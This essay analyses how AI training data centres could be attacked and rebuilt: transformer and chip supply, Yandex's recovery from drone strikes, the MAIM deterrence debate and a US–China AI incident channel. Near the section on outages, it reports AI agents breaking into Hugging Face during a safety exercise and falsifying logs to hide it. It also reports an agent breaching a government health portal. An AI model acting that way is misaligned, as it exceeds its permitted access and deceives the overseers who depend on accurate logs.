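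Rystad Energy expects nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes of new transformer factory capacity in 2026, with the United States in the lead. If the new factories can produce that much every year, and a gigawatt site needs 2 gigavolt-amperes of large transformers, including some redundancy, they could equip about 100 sites a year. But most of the output will go to power grids, and new factories take time to reach full production. The Foreign Policy Research Institute counts only two American plants able to make the large units that defence-critical data centres need. It relies on delivery data from 2023 and 2024, so its assessment may be somewhat out of date.

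Buyers also have to wait for other equipment. GE Vernova, one of three companies that make most of the world's largest gas turbines, expected to have 80 gigawatts of orders and reservations by the end of 2025, enough to fill its factories into 2029. Smaller turbines and piston engines generally arrive sooner. The wait for AI chips depends heavily on a buyer's place in the queue. In July 2025 Nvidia's chief executive reportedly said that restarting production of one older chip from scratch would take nine months.

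| Equipment | Wait for a new order | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Large power transformers | Two to three years, sometimes four | Wood Mackenzie in 2025, pv magazine in 2026 |
| Switchgear | About 10 months | Wood Mackenzie in 2025 |
| Large gas turbines | Three years or more | One maker's order book at the end of 2025 |
| Large chillers | About 6 to 12 months | Rough industry quotations from 2025 |
| AI chips | About 9 months, longer behind other customers | Nvidia's reported estimate from 2025 |

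All these times are for peacetime. In a war, power companies and the owners of other damaged sites would order the same equipment, and the government would decide who gets it first. A war with China would also cut off supplies. The Foreign Policy Research Institute says that China makes more than 70 percent of the world's transformer steel and dominates part of the supply chain for the optical links between racks. Japan, South Korea and the United States also make transformer steel, but they could hardly replace that much quickly.

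### Yandex under sanctions

Yandex had to look for replacement equipment during a war and under sanctions. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) cites a Kommersant report in which an industry source said deliveries could take up to six months. The source expected Yandex to buy through several channels, including abroad. Other market participants thought it would be nearly impossible to get large numbers of servers before the end of 2026, partly because other cloud companies would be buying too.

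The six months covers only delivery of equipment, so installation and testing would add to it. An outsider also made the estimate early, when Yandex itself couldn't give a date. Other outsiders were more pessimistic, including Mikhail Klimarev, a Russian internet activist, who doubted that repairs were possible "in half a year, a year, or even at all", according to The New Indian Express' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services*. But he was speaking before Yandex said that its supercomputers had survived. If they did, Yandex avoided the hardest purchase, because ordinary servers are much easier to obtain under sanctions than thousands of advanced AI chips.

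Yandex restored services much faster than it could replace equipment. On 29 October, its key services were running again but the company was still assessing the damage, Vedomosti reported. It had agreed with three rival cloud companies to speed up the transfer of affected customers. Its payment business restored access to money before loans and transaction histories. Taxi drivers took orders by phone and received addresses by text message.

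A training run has few substitutes of that kind, so its recovery depends more on hardware. Planning for the loss of more than one data centre would also help. Yandex had run drills for losing one, but not for losing three.

### If the chip factories stop too

Unlike the sanctions that restrict Russia's chip supply, a war over Taiwan could stop the supply of chips to almost the whole world. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips, including those designed by Nvidia, Google and AMD. Taiwan produces about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, by common estimates.

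A war between the United States and China could destroy installed chips and cut off the supply of new ones at the same time. China could halt Taiwan's chip production within weeks by blockading the island, without attacking the factories, because Taiwan imports nearly all its energy. The factories also depend on imported chemicals, and on maintenance and parts from Dutch, Japanese and American toolmakers.

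Production elsewhere has grown, but it doesn't yet cover every step. TSMC's first factory in Arizona makes chips on a 4-nanometre process and produced its first wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in October 2025. TSMC announced the factory with a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month. Each wafer has room for about 60 of the very large dies used in AI chips. If half the wafers went to AI chips, half the dies worked and each finished chip needed two, the factory would produce enough dies for about 150,000 chips a month. A gigawatt site with 10,000 racks holds 720,000 chips, so the factory could in principle supply the silicon for one in about five months.

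Besides the silicon, an AI chip needs advanced packaging, which joins the processor to stacks of fast memory. In 2025 TSMC still did that step for its AI chips in Taiwan. Amkor is building a packaging plant in Arizona and expects to start production in early 2028, and TSMC plans one there too. Intel already does advanced packaging in New Mexico, but designers would have to adapt their chips to its method. The memory comes mostly from South Korea, which could also be drawn into the war. Newer AI chips also need a 3-nanometre process, which TSMC has planned to start in Arizona in 2027.

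Samsung and Intel can make advanced processors in South Korea and the United States. Moving a design to a new manufacturer usually takes a year or more, because engineers have to redo much of the layout and testing. Japan's Rapidus aims for mass production in 2027 but has no record of making chips in volume. So for at least the next year or two, losing Taiwan would leave American developers with a small and uncertain supply of new AI chips.

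Export controls already keep Chinese AI companies from openly buying TSMC's best chips, so China relies on smuggling and on its own manufacturer, SMIC. SMIC makes less advanced chips in limited numbers, and Chinese companies also struggle to get enough fast memory. China would enter a war with far fewer chips than the United States, but it would lose a smaller share of its supply as long as its factories survived. Several of the most important factories are in or near Shanghai, within reach of American forces.

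With new supply cut off, a country has to rebuild from the chips it already has. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the United States has about 14 million H100-equivalents, and that one of the largest sites holds about 1.1 million. Losing it would remove about 8 percent of the stock. Enough chips would remain to continue even a very large training run, but other companies would own most of them and be using them for other work.

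### Spares, shared reserves and standard designs

Storing spare transformers is the cheapest way to shorten a long recovery. If a gigawatt site needs ten at $10 million each, a full set of spares costs $100 million, about 0.25% of the site's price. Transformers last for decades, so the spares keep most of their value. They should be stored where an attack on the site won't reach them. A large unit can weigh several hundred tonnes, and North America has only a few dozen rail wagons that can carry the heaviest ones, so the owner also needs a tested route to the site.

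Keeping spare chips is much less attractive. Holding 10 percent of the servers and networks in reserve would tie up $2.6 billion per gigawatt, and the equipment would lose about $500 million of its value each year. It would be better to use those chips at another site until they are needed in an emergency.

If ten owners share one reserve of ten transformers instead of each keeping their own, each pays $10 million rather than $100 million. The shared reserve is enough for an accident or attack at one site. But if a peer adversary damages four sites at once, the owners would need up to 40 transformers and would have only the ten in the reserve.

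American power companies have had a programme for sharing spare transformers since 2006, but it was designed for terrorist attacks and its members are utilities, not data-centre owners. The Foreign Policy Research Institute wants the government to set up a strategic reserve of grid components and give the most important data centres priority access to transformers. The US Department of Energy considered a federal transformer reserve in 2017 and recommended relying on industry instead. A public reserve now looks more reasonable because waits for new transformers have grown much longer, though hospitals and water companies should usually receive replacements before a training site does.

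In Ukraine, repeated attacks have depleted a shared stock of replacement energy equipment. By November 2025, more than 30 countries had donated over €1 billion of equipment through one fund. Yet Oleksiy Povolotskiy, who ran the recovery office at the energy company DTEK, warned that reserves of compatible equipment could run out within a year, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Destroy. Fix. Repeat*. DTEK was looking as far as Africa and the Middle East for equipment that fitted its Soviet-era plants, and Ukrainian factories could take months or years to make new parts.

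Standard designs would make spare transformers more useful, because each one could replace units at many sites. In a 2012 test, an American government programme moved three modular transformers by road from St Louis to Houston and had them running within a week. Together they served as one large transformer, and their smaller size made them easier to transport. If a custom unit costs $10 million and a standard one costs 10 percent more, using ten standard units adds $10 million to the price of a site. Agreeing on a design could take years, and the benefit comes only once some of the units are in storage. A defect in the design would also affect every site that uses it.

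### Using the chips that survive

If the chips survive but the site doesn't, the owner can move them, as Yandex says it did with its three supercomputers. Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said the machines work independently and can be kept in different places. That makes them much easier to rehouse than one large cluster.

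At a gigawatt site, crews would have to move 10,000 racks weighing well over a tonne each. At 100 racks a day, that would take more than three months. Transport, breakages and reinstallation would cost about $780 million if they came to 3 percent of the equipment's value. Finding a powered and cooled hall for the racks would be harder. Building one in advance for the whole cluster would cost up to $12 billion, based on Epoch AI's figures. A developer could instead prepare its other sites to take a few hundred extra racks each.

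Data centres that run finished models offer a quicker source of computing. Yandex automatically switches some servers to training each evening when traffic falls, according to an executive quoted by CNews. A large developer could do the same after an attack by limiting free users, delaying less urgent requests and loading training software on the chips this frees up.

How quickly a developer can convert an inference site to training depends mainly on the site's network. The conversion might take hours or days if the site already has fast links between racks. Otherwise, technicians may need months to add cables and switches, or the developer has to use a training method that exchanges updates only occasionally. Chips designed only for inference may be unusable for training.

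Suppose a developer loses its one-gigawatt training site halfway through a 100-day run, and converts four inference sites of 125 megawatts each. They have half the power of the lost site. If training across four sites also needs 1.3 times as much computing, as on the trend described earlier, the remaining 50 days of work take

50 × 1.3 ÷ 0.5 = 130 days.

Waiting 6 months for new chips and then finishing the training run at full speed would take about 230 days. Converting equipment from serving users to training costs roughly $7 million a day in lost use, or about $0.9 billion over 130 days. It also leaves less equipment to run finished models when the armed forces may want to use them more.

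| Remedy | Rough cost for a gigawatt site | How soon it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Own spare transformers | $100 million | Weeks to three months |
| Shared reserve with ten members | $10 million per member | Weeks to three months, while stocks last |
| Standard designs | $10 million extra, plus the spares | Weeks, but only after years of preparation |
| Moving surviving chips | $780 million, plus a hall to put them in | Weeks for a few thousand chips, months for a large cluster |
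| Converting inference sites | $7 million a day for half a gigawatt | Hours to months |

These cost estimates depend on the assumptions above and could easily be off by a factor of two. Spare transformers and a tested plan for converting inference sites to training look like the best first investments, because together they cover the loss of power and the loss of chips. A developer with only one site has nothing to convert, so it would need an advance agreement to use another company's site.

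### Endurance as national strategy

In the July 2026 RAND essay *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson argues that countries should treat recovery as a source of competitive advantage. Most national strategies are designed for a sprint to the most advanced AI. Jackson expects a marathon afterwards, in which a country's success depends on the benefits it gains from AI minus the losses from everything that goes wrong. A country that loses the sprint but copes better with disruption could still come out ahead.

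Jackson writes about accidents and misuse of AI systems, not missile strikes. His argument still applies fairly well to training sites, since a country that restores its computing in six months has an advantage over one that needs two years. He also counts data centres, and the power and water they need, as critical infrastructure for AI.

In one of Jackson's illustrations, the runner-up loses 5 percent less to disruption than the winner. How soon the runner-up catches up depends heavily on the size of those losses. Suppose the winner gains 100 units of benefit a year and loses 95 to disruption, leaving 5. The runner-up starts three years later but loses only 90.25, so it nets 9.75 a year and catches up about six years after the winner's start. If disruption takes only 10 units a year from the winner, a runner-up that loses 5 percent less needs more than 500 years to catch up. Jackson accepts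 that resilience matters less when disruption is mild.

The argument also excludes futures in which the first country to build very advanced AI gains a large and lasting lead. A government that expects such a lead has reason to put every available transformer and chip into new sites. Jackson replies that resilience is a hedge against an uncertain future, which is reasonable as long as resilience costs little.

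Jackson acknowledges that fallback systems can be less efficient and cost money to maintain. Companies may also underinvest if they expect a weakly protected neighbour's or supplier's failure to disrupt them anyway. For example, a developer with spare transformers still can't train if the local power company can't replace its own. Jackson suggests that firms work together on this or that governments take the lead. Governments could, for example, offer subsidies or require minimum stocks.

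He also argues that many resilience measures need not slow AI development, because they concern how people use AI rather than how they build it. Stockpiling spare hardware is more likely to slow it. While factories can't meet demand, storing a transformer makes a new site or a city wait longer for one. The government could reduce these delays by ordering a reserve from the new factories over several years, instead of trying to buy it all during a crisis.

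## How vulnerable training sites affect decisions in a crisis

A training site's weaknesses can influence whether a rival attacks it, and whether its owner speeds up training, slows it down or bargains when relations deteriorate. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes the best-known theory about this, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which the threat of sabotage serves as a deterrent.

For Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to work, the state that is falling behind must regard a rival's decisive lead as intolerable, see that lead coming, be able to disable the rival's project in time, and convince the rival that it would do so. The leading state must also prefer slowing down to risking a war. If all these conditions hold, neither side races to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything), because each expects the other to disable its project.

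IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that states are already in this situation from their claim that states should make it more stable. The first is a prediction about how governments will behave. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney reject it in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

### Whether a rival's lead is intolerable

The argument for the first premise is that a superintelligence would help its owner build still better AI, break into enemy networks, plan battles and design weapons. Together these advantages might let the owner defeat even a nuclear-armed state. A government that expected this might risk war now rather than accept certain subordination later.

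Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the gap between the leader and the runner-up would grow so wide. When they wrote, China was about six months behind the United States and progress was fairly steady. A follower could also steal the leader's model weights, and a state with well-protected nuclear weapons could still deter an attack without having the best AI. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, adds that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks, would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state with AGI would still need to turn it into wealth and military power at an acceptable cost, which might sometimes be unworkable.

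In a reply under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a commenter who is apparently one of MAIM's authors accepts much of this and says that states have less reason to sabotage each other if the gap in their AI capabilities stays small. The danger comes if AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates, because a lead of a few months could then become a very large lead in capability. On this view, stealing model weights is a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap.

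The premise therefore depends on a sudden acceleration, which may never come. But a government that expects one may act even if it is wrong. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but isn't the guiding goal for Chinese developers that it is in Silicon Valley. Chinese leaders have little reason to risk a war over an American AGI if they don't expect it to dominate them, though if they change their minds late, they may do so quickly.

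### Whether anyone would see it coming

A rival can easily find the largest campuses, but satellite images show little about what the models inside can do. Wildeford and Delaney count this among the differences between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, so the leading state can keep advancing without any single step looking like a reason to go to war.

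The posted reply proposes drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. It says that such a project would probably take months and that rivals could notice and disrupt it. Governments could refine the line over time through official talks and unofficial meetings of experts.

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) criticised that choice of trigger in *Refining MAIM* (2025) because automated research could begin out of sight and advance faster than a government can notice it, agree on a response and act. He argued that states would need to choose an earlier trigger that is easier to recognise.

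Abecassis's argument is stronger. Automated researchers are already trained models, so a developer could run them at many ordinary data centres, and the clearest warning might not come from the big training campus. A limit set at an earlier stage, such as a cap on the computing used for one training run, is easier to check, but it would also forbid a lot of harmless work, which makes it harder for governments to accept.

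Spies could fill some of the gap in what a rival knows, and the weak security that outside experts found at American AI companies in 2025 probably made spying easier. A site built to RAND's Security Level 5 would protect its model from theft, but it would also keep a rival from seeing inside, and the rival may then assume the worst.

### Whether a rival could disable the project

Hendrycks and colleagues' argument depends on sabotage being relatively easy. Wildeford and Delaney answer that a cyberattack may not stop a project, that its owner can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move the training elsewhere, and that a determined government could put the work underground. The posted reply says that all current large-scale projects are vulnerable because they need so much computing in one place. It acknowledges that this may change, in which case it proposes that states agree to keep projects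 vulnerable.

The 2026 strikes support a weaker version of the premise, which is that an attack delays the victim. Ukraine stopped operations at two Yandex sites, but the company restored its key services in about two weeks, and a good backup of a model survives the loss of any building. The value of the delay depends on how close the race is. If the attacker is six months behind and the victim needs a year to recover, the attacker ends up six months ahead. The victim then has the same reason to strike the attacker's sites.

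The vulnerability is also less mutual than MAIM implies, because Chinese sites are more exposed to conventional weapons than American ones. To attack American sites, China would have to rely mainly on cyberattacks, agents with small drones, or interference with the power supply. These might shut down a site for days or weeks, but probably not for years. IAPS suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it can't otherwise compete in AI. If so, the balance between the US and China would depend partly on Russia.

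### Whether the threat is believable

A threat deters only if the other side expects the threatening state to carry it out. Wildeford and Delaney say the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders who took that seriously might prefer to live with an American lead. American leaders, in turn, might think a Chinese threat was a bluff. Most governments also regard training a model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as an act of war, and MAIM works only if that view changes.

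The escalation ladder in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) partly addresses the problem of credibility, because a state that can begin with covert sabotage doesn't have to threaten a war that nobody thinks it would start. But covert sabotage is a weak deterrent. If the victim blames its own engineers for a failed run, it learns nothing about what its rival will tolerate and tries again. If the attacker makes sure the victim knows who did it, the attack works better as a warning but is more likely to provoke retaliation.

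Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). Calling deterrence the best option is a more modest claim than calling it reliable, and easier to defend because an unrestrained race is also dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States would promise massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, harden the sites, and make it difficult for rivals to judge the projects' progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreement on red lines.

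Domestic politics might decide whether a president slows American AI in response to a Chinese threat. A president who did so would face accusations of giving in to blackmail, even if slowing down was sensible.

MAIM is more convincing as an explanation of why a government might attack than as a prediction that fear of attack will keep the peace. Each of the critics' objections is a reason to think deterrence would be less stable, and none rules out a frightened government deciding to strike anyway.

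### What the Center for a New American Security report says

CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI* on 27 August 2026. Its main author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration. News reports a week later described it as a call to bomb Chinese data centres, which overstates its recommendations.

The report assumes that AGI exists or is near and considers four phases: both states are pursuing it, one is close, one has it, and both have it. In a passage quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, it says a state that is behind could try to "sabotage the leading state's AGI systems" through infiltration or cyberattack. It suggests that a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. It calls kinetic attacks the "final option", the most dangerous and the one with the greatest risk of escalation.

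CNAS's own page lists nine recommendations, none of which is to carry out a strike. The closest is for the government to rehearse, in an exercise, when and how the United States might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. Another is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops AGI first. The list also includes diplomatic channels with China and better ways to track progress towards AGI.

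Stokes went somewhat further at an online event on 3 September, saying that American agencies, including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. The report's critics are right that it treats a preventive strike, before China has finished an AGI, as something to consider. The OECD's machine-written entry *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* turns this into a proposal for strikes, though it carries a warning that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views.

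William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that attacking data centres over what they might do in future would be "the height of recklessness". Such an attack could start a shooting war between two nuclear powers. TechRadar asked how anyone would verify that China had AGI, and whether the same reasoning would entitle China to bomb American sites. The report's reference to "the leading state" seems to raise the second question, because the United States is currently ahead.

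The reaction in Beijing was harsher. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called talk of force against civilian infrastructure indistinguishable from terrorism and pointed out how often staff move between CNAS and the US government. The newspaper has an interest in making American policy look reckless, but its reaction shows a risk of publishing such options. An exercise that Washington regards as prudent planning can look to China like preparation for an attack, giving it a reason to hide or harden its sites.

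CNAS is right that a government should think about these choices before a crisis. A good exercise would also have one team argue for doing nothing and another play a China that has just lost its main training site.

### Hardening compared with nuclear forces

Nuclear strategists generally think that protected weapons make a crisis safer. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes how each Cold War superpower could expect the other to destroy it in a second strike, even if its own surprise attack succeeded. A country whose missiles are in submarines or deep silos doesn't have to fire them at the first alarm, and its enemy gains little by attacking early.

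Like hardened missile silos, hardened training sites reduce some of the pressure to act quickly in a crisis. An owner who expects the site to survive has less reason to rush a training run or demand an early attack on the enemy's launchers. But a training cluster can't retaliate, so protecting it adds little to the punishment an attacker should expect. American submarines would deter a nuclear attack equally well if every data centre in the country were destroyed. Unlike a missile sitting in a silo, a protected cluster also keeps producing the model that the rival fears.

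Missile defences have a reputation for making crises more dangerous. A country that could shoot down most incoming missiles might attack first and hope to stop the enemy's weakened reply. The enemy would then have reason to build more missiles or to fire sooner. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this reasoning in 1972, when they signed a treaty limiting such defences. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

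Under MAIM, a fortified data centre resembles a missile defence because it takes away the rival's means of stopping a bid for dominance, so Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to build such fortifications. But the comparison exaggerates the immediate danger, because a country that can no longer sabotage its rival's computing still has its nuclear weapons. It becomes less safe only if the protected project later produces something that can defeat those weapons. Goldstein and Salib ask whether AGI could break nuclear deterrence, and the question remains open.

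The effect also depends on what an operator builds. Nets, concrete around transformers and fire walls between halls protect a site against drones, weaker states and accidents. They would not stop a peer adversary willing to use heavy missiles, so they should hardly alarm one. Burying a gigawatt of computing inside a mountain is more likely to cause alarm, because it takes years, observers can watch it happen, and it suggests that the owner expects to do something worth attacking. The ordinary measures seem good for both safety and stability, but deep burial could make a crisis worse, even for an owner who can afford it.

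### A strike decision in numbers

Suppose that a strike succeeds with probability *p*, that success is worth 100 to the attacker, and that striking costs 50 whether or not it succeeds. The cost stands for retaliation, lost trade and the risk of a wider war. All the numbers are invented. The attacker's expected net gain is

100 × *p* − 50.

If the site is unprotected and the attack's probability of success, *p*, is 0.8, the net gain is 30, and the attacker has reason to strike. If hardening lowers *p* to 0.3, the net gain is −20, and the attacker does better not to strike. The break-even point is 0.5, so an imperfect defence can still deter an attack if it lowers *p* below that.

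A rival who sees the defence being built has a reason to attack before it is finished, because striking now brings a net gain of 30, while waiting until the work is done brings nothing.

This leaves out why the rival hasn't struck already. One likely reason is that it doesn't yet know whether the project is dangerous. Suppose it will find out next year, and that stopping a harmless project is worth nothing to it. If it thinks the chance of danger is 70 percent, striking today has an expected value of 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 − 50 = 6. If the site will still be unprotected next year, the rival can wait and strike only if the project turns out to be dangerous. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.7 × 30 = 21, so the rival waits. If hardening will be complete by then, waiting is worth nothing, so the rival strikes today.

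| Rival's estimate that the project is dangerous | Strike today | Wait, site stays unprotected | Wait, hardening finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | −18 | 12 | 0 |
| 70 percent | 6 | 21 | 0 |
| 100 percent | 30 | 30 | 0 |

With these numbers, hardening provokes an early strike only if the rival is more than 62.5 percent sure of the danger. Below that, the rival accepts the finished defence. An owner can therefore reduce the risk during construction by alarming the rival less, for example by postponing the most contentious training until the defences are complete. It is better still to build the defences before the chips arrive, because a strike then would destroy little except concrete.

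Spare parts can also deter an attack. If they halve the delay that a strike causes, reducing the value of success to 50, an attack on the unprotected site brings a net loss of 10. A rival would have years to watch a mountain hall being built, but a store of transformers can be ready sooner. The spares deter a rival only if it knows about them, so the owner should reveal that they exist but keep their location secret.

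The government can also try to increase the losses an attacker would expect from a strike. If those losses are 90, even a strike with an 80 percent chance of success leaves the attacker 10 worse off on average. CSIS proposes that the government declare an attack on critical American companies to be an attack on the United States. The government would keep the list of companies vague, to extend the protection widely, and respond to the first test with "decisive force". The vagueness may deter some attackers, but it could also lead a rival to hit a site without realising that Washington had committed itself to war over it. Promising decisive force is also dangerous when nobody is sure who attacked.

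A fixed loss of 50 probably understates the danger of a strike between nuclear powers. If a strike carries a 1 percent chance of nuclear war, and the attacker would lose 10,000 on the same scale in such a war, that risk alone adds an expected loss of 100. No value of *p* then makes the strike worthwhile. Hartung objects to attacking China because of the same risk. It also applies to a Chinese attack on the United States, so there is good reason to expect both governments to hold back unless one of them misjudges the risk.

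### Outages that look like attacks

In July 2026, a loose conductor in Virginia caused thousands of megawatts of data-centre load to disconnect from the grid. There was no crisis at the time, so engineers looked for a mechanical fault. If the same thing had happened during a confrontation over Taiwan, officials who knew that Chinese hackers had spent years inside American utilities' networks might have suspected that a war was starting.

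Coincidences of this kind are likely enough to plan for. The eastern United States had three such losses of 1,500 megawatts or more in the two years to July 2026. At that rate, a 30-day crisis has about a 12 percent chance of including one by accident. Three events are too few for a precise estimate, and the true chance could well be higher because the number of large sites is growing. Smaller failures inside a training cluster happen throughout the day.

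A government has more time to interpret a data-centre outage than a missile warning. When missiles are on the way, a leader who fears losing the country's own missiles may feel forced to decide within minutes. Losing a training site doesn't weaken the ability to retaliate, so the government can wait a week for the grid operator's records and the engineers' report, then respond if the evidence points to an attack. It would help if the government adopted a rule in peacetime that it will not respond militarily to an outage until investigators have confirmed the physical cause.

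Even when an attack is confirmed, it may not be clear who carried it out. Anyone can launch a small drone from a nearby field. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods, which would make it easier to plant false evidence. A third country might plant such evidence if it wanted the two leading powers to fight.

AI agents could also attack without government approval. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health-data portal. If an American agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would see an attack from American computers and could not easily tell whether Washington had ordered it. Washington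 would face the same problem if the agent were Chinese.

### Moving equipment and finishing early

A training site is easier to damage while its owner is fortifying it or moving its equipment elsewhere. Crews who build a shelter around a transformer have to switch the transformer off, which uses up the site's spare capacity. Server racks being moved by lorry have no fire walls or air defence to protect them. Moving the equipment out of a gigawatt site would take months, and for most of that time neither the old site nor the new one could run a full-size training job.

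Moving equipment can also look like preparation for war. If satellite images show a country emptying its most exposed data centres, its rival may conclude that an attack is coming. Owners should therefore move equipment in calm periods, one group of halls at a time. Once a crisis has begun, it is usually better to leave the chips where they are and send copies of the model checkpoint to other sites, because sending them takes minutes and attracts no attention.

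An owner who fears losing the site may also want to finish the current run early. By the common formula for learning curves, stopping after 80 days of a planned 100 raises the avoidable part of the model's error by only about 3.4 percent. The developer would still need the last phase of the run, in which training normally makes smaller and smaller changes to the weights, but it can start that phase earlier.

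The greater danger is that the developer shortens testing after training. A military that receives a new model during a crisis may use it before anyone knows how it fails. A rival that learns the developer is hurrying has less time to decide whether to strike. Anyone who thinks a model could be powerful enough to decide a war should be especially reluctant to skip testing, because losing control of such a model would be a disaster for its owner too.

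In "Racing Toward Clarity", a contribution to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development of AGI could make relations between the major powers more stable. The argument has some merit, since uncertainty about who is ahead adds to the fear that motivates a preventive strike. But the leader would have to remove that uncertainty without frightening the other side into acting first, and the most dangerous period is probably the last few months before the result is known.

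### Whether training matters in a short war

In a war that lasts three weeks, most training runs would make no difference because the armed forces would fight with the models they already had. If the war starts at a random point in a 100-day run, an uninterrupted run has a 21 percent chance of finishing within 21 days. The developer would then still have to test the model and fit it into military systems.

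An owner who pauses training could still use the site's chips to run finished models for intelligence analysts or for defence against cyberattacks. Engineers can also use a very small part of a large cluster to adapt an existing model to new data, such as images of a weapon seen for the first time. An attacker in a short war would therefore have military reasons to disrupt computing in general, but seldom a good reason to use scarce missiles against the largest training run.

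The calculation changes after several months, because runs that were under way when the war began would have finished or failed, and the side with better models might gain an advantage in designing weapons or finding software flaws. If the war lasts years, training capacity matters about as much as other heavy industry, and the supply of chips and electrical transformers may matter more than the sites.

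In a preventive war over AI, the attacker's purpose would be to stop a training run, so the training site would be the first target however short the war. Each side would therefore infer the other's aims from what it struck first. A strike on ports and air bases suggests a war about territory, whereas a strike on one remote training campus suggests that the attacker wants to stop a project and perhaps nothing else. The attacker might say so, and the victim would have to decide quickly whether to believe it.

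### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents after President Xi's visit to Washington in late September 2026. The two governments described it in almost the same words, except that the White House called the technology "super intelligence", the term President Trump prefers, and the Chinese government called it AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also set up a separate dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November.

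The announcement left out the details that would matter most in a crisis. The Greek technology site InfoCom (2026) noted that it gave no starting date and didn't specify which incidents would justify a call or what each side would have to disclose. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that in November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue existed and the two countries were establishing a direct channel for prompt warnings about serious incidents. That suggests the channel wasn't yet fully working. It is unclear whether the November exchange took place.

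Specialists who spoke to VOA mostly imagined using the channel to report AI systems that had gone wrong. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected it to be used typically when an AI agent gains unauthorized access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested using it for incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished research accidents from deliberate attacks and said both leaders should quickly learn of anything affecting nuclear command systems.

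According to Triolo, before the United States and China can share reports of serious AI incidents, each government must require its own AI companies to report them. The two governments also need a common threshold for passing reports on, and each needs technical staff for the work. Without the domestic requirement, an American official might have to ask a company what happened while a Chinese counterpart waits on the phone.

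None of these examples covers a training site that loses power. That case would be worth adding, because a government could easily send a short message saying that a large site has lost power, that the cause seems to be a failed line, and that it is not treating the outage as an attack. The side under suspicion could use the channel to deny involvement and offer evidence. A guilty government could lie, but a false denial would damage its credibility in later crises, and an innocent government would at least have a quick way to respond.

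A channel also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Trained technical staff who talk every week about minor incidents would be more likely to answer than ministers who speak only in emergencies. Triolo thought the channel could stay useful in tense periods if both sides protected the sensitive information shared through it.

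### Notification, inspection and limits

Besides emergencies, states could notify each other before a large site shuts down for maintenance, an operator moves a cluster, or builders work on shelters. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other before test launches of long-range missiles, which made a test harder to mistake for an attack. Notices about data centres could give a region and a range of dates without naming the building. They would have to start well before a crisis, because a first notice during one would look like a trick.

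Inspection provides more information but requires more trust. Inspectors could count chips, check that a site follows an agreed limit on training, or confirm that a new concrete roof covers an ordinary cluster. The reply to Wildeford and Delaney favours such measures, with states disclosing how much computing power they have, where it is and what they use it for. But inspections would also make the sites harder to protect, because a rival would learn which building matters most and how its power and cooling are arranged, and would keep that knowledge if the agreement collapsed. It would be safer to limit inspectors to chip counts and sealed measuring devices, and to keep them out of the rooms that house power and cooling equipment.

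Limits on training would directly address the fear of a sudden decisive lead, but neither government seems ready for them. Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thought the summit's modest results might be close to the most the two countries could agree on. He said cooperation is harder because China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

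A promise not to attack each other's data centres would require less of both sides and has a precedent. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992, through several military crises. A similar agreement could cover civilian training sites and the substations that serve them. Each side would choose which sites to list and would probably leave out those used for military work.

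A government can't credibly promise to leave a rival's training sites alone under MAIM, which works only if each side believes that the other might attack. The government could exempt projects that break an agreed limit on training from its promise, but then the protection would depend on inspectors who can tell whether the limit holds. Until such inspectors exist, the promise looks like the better choice, because a state that broke it would lose some trust and goodwill, while a state that misjudged a MAIM threat could start a war over a model that might never have worked.
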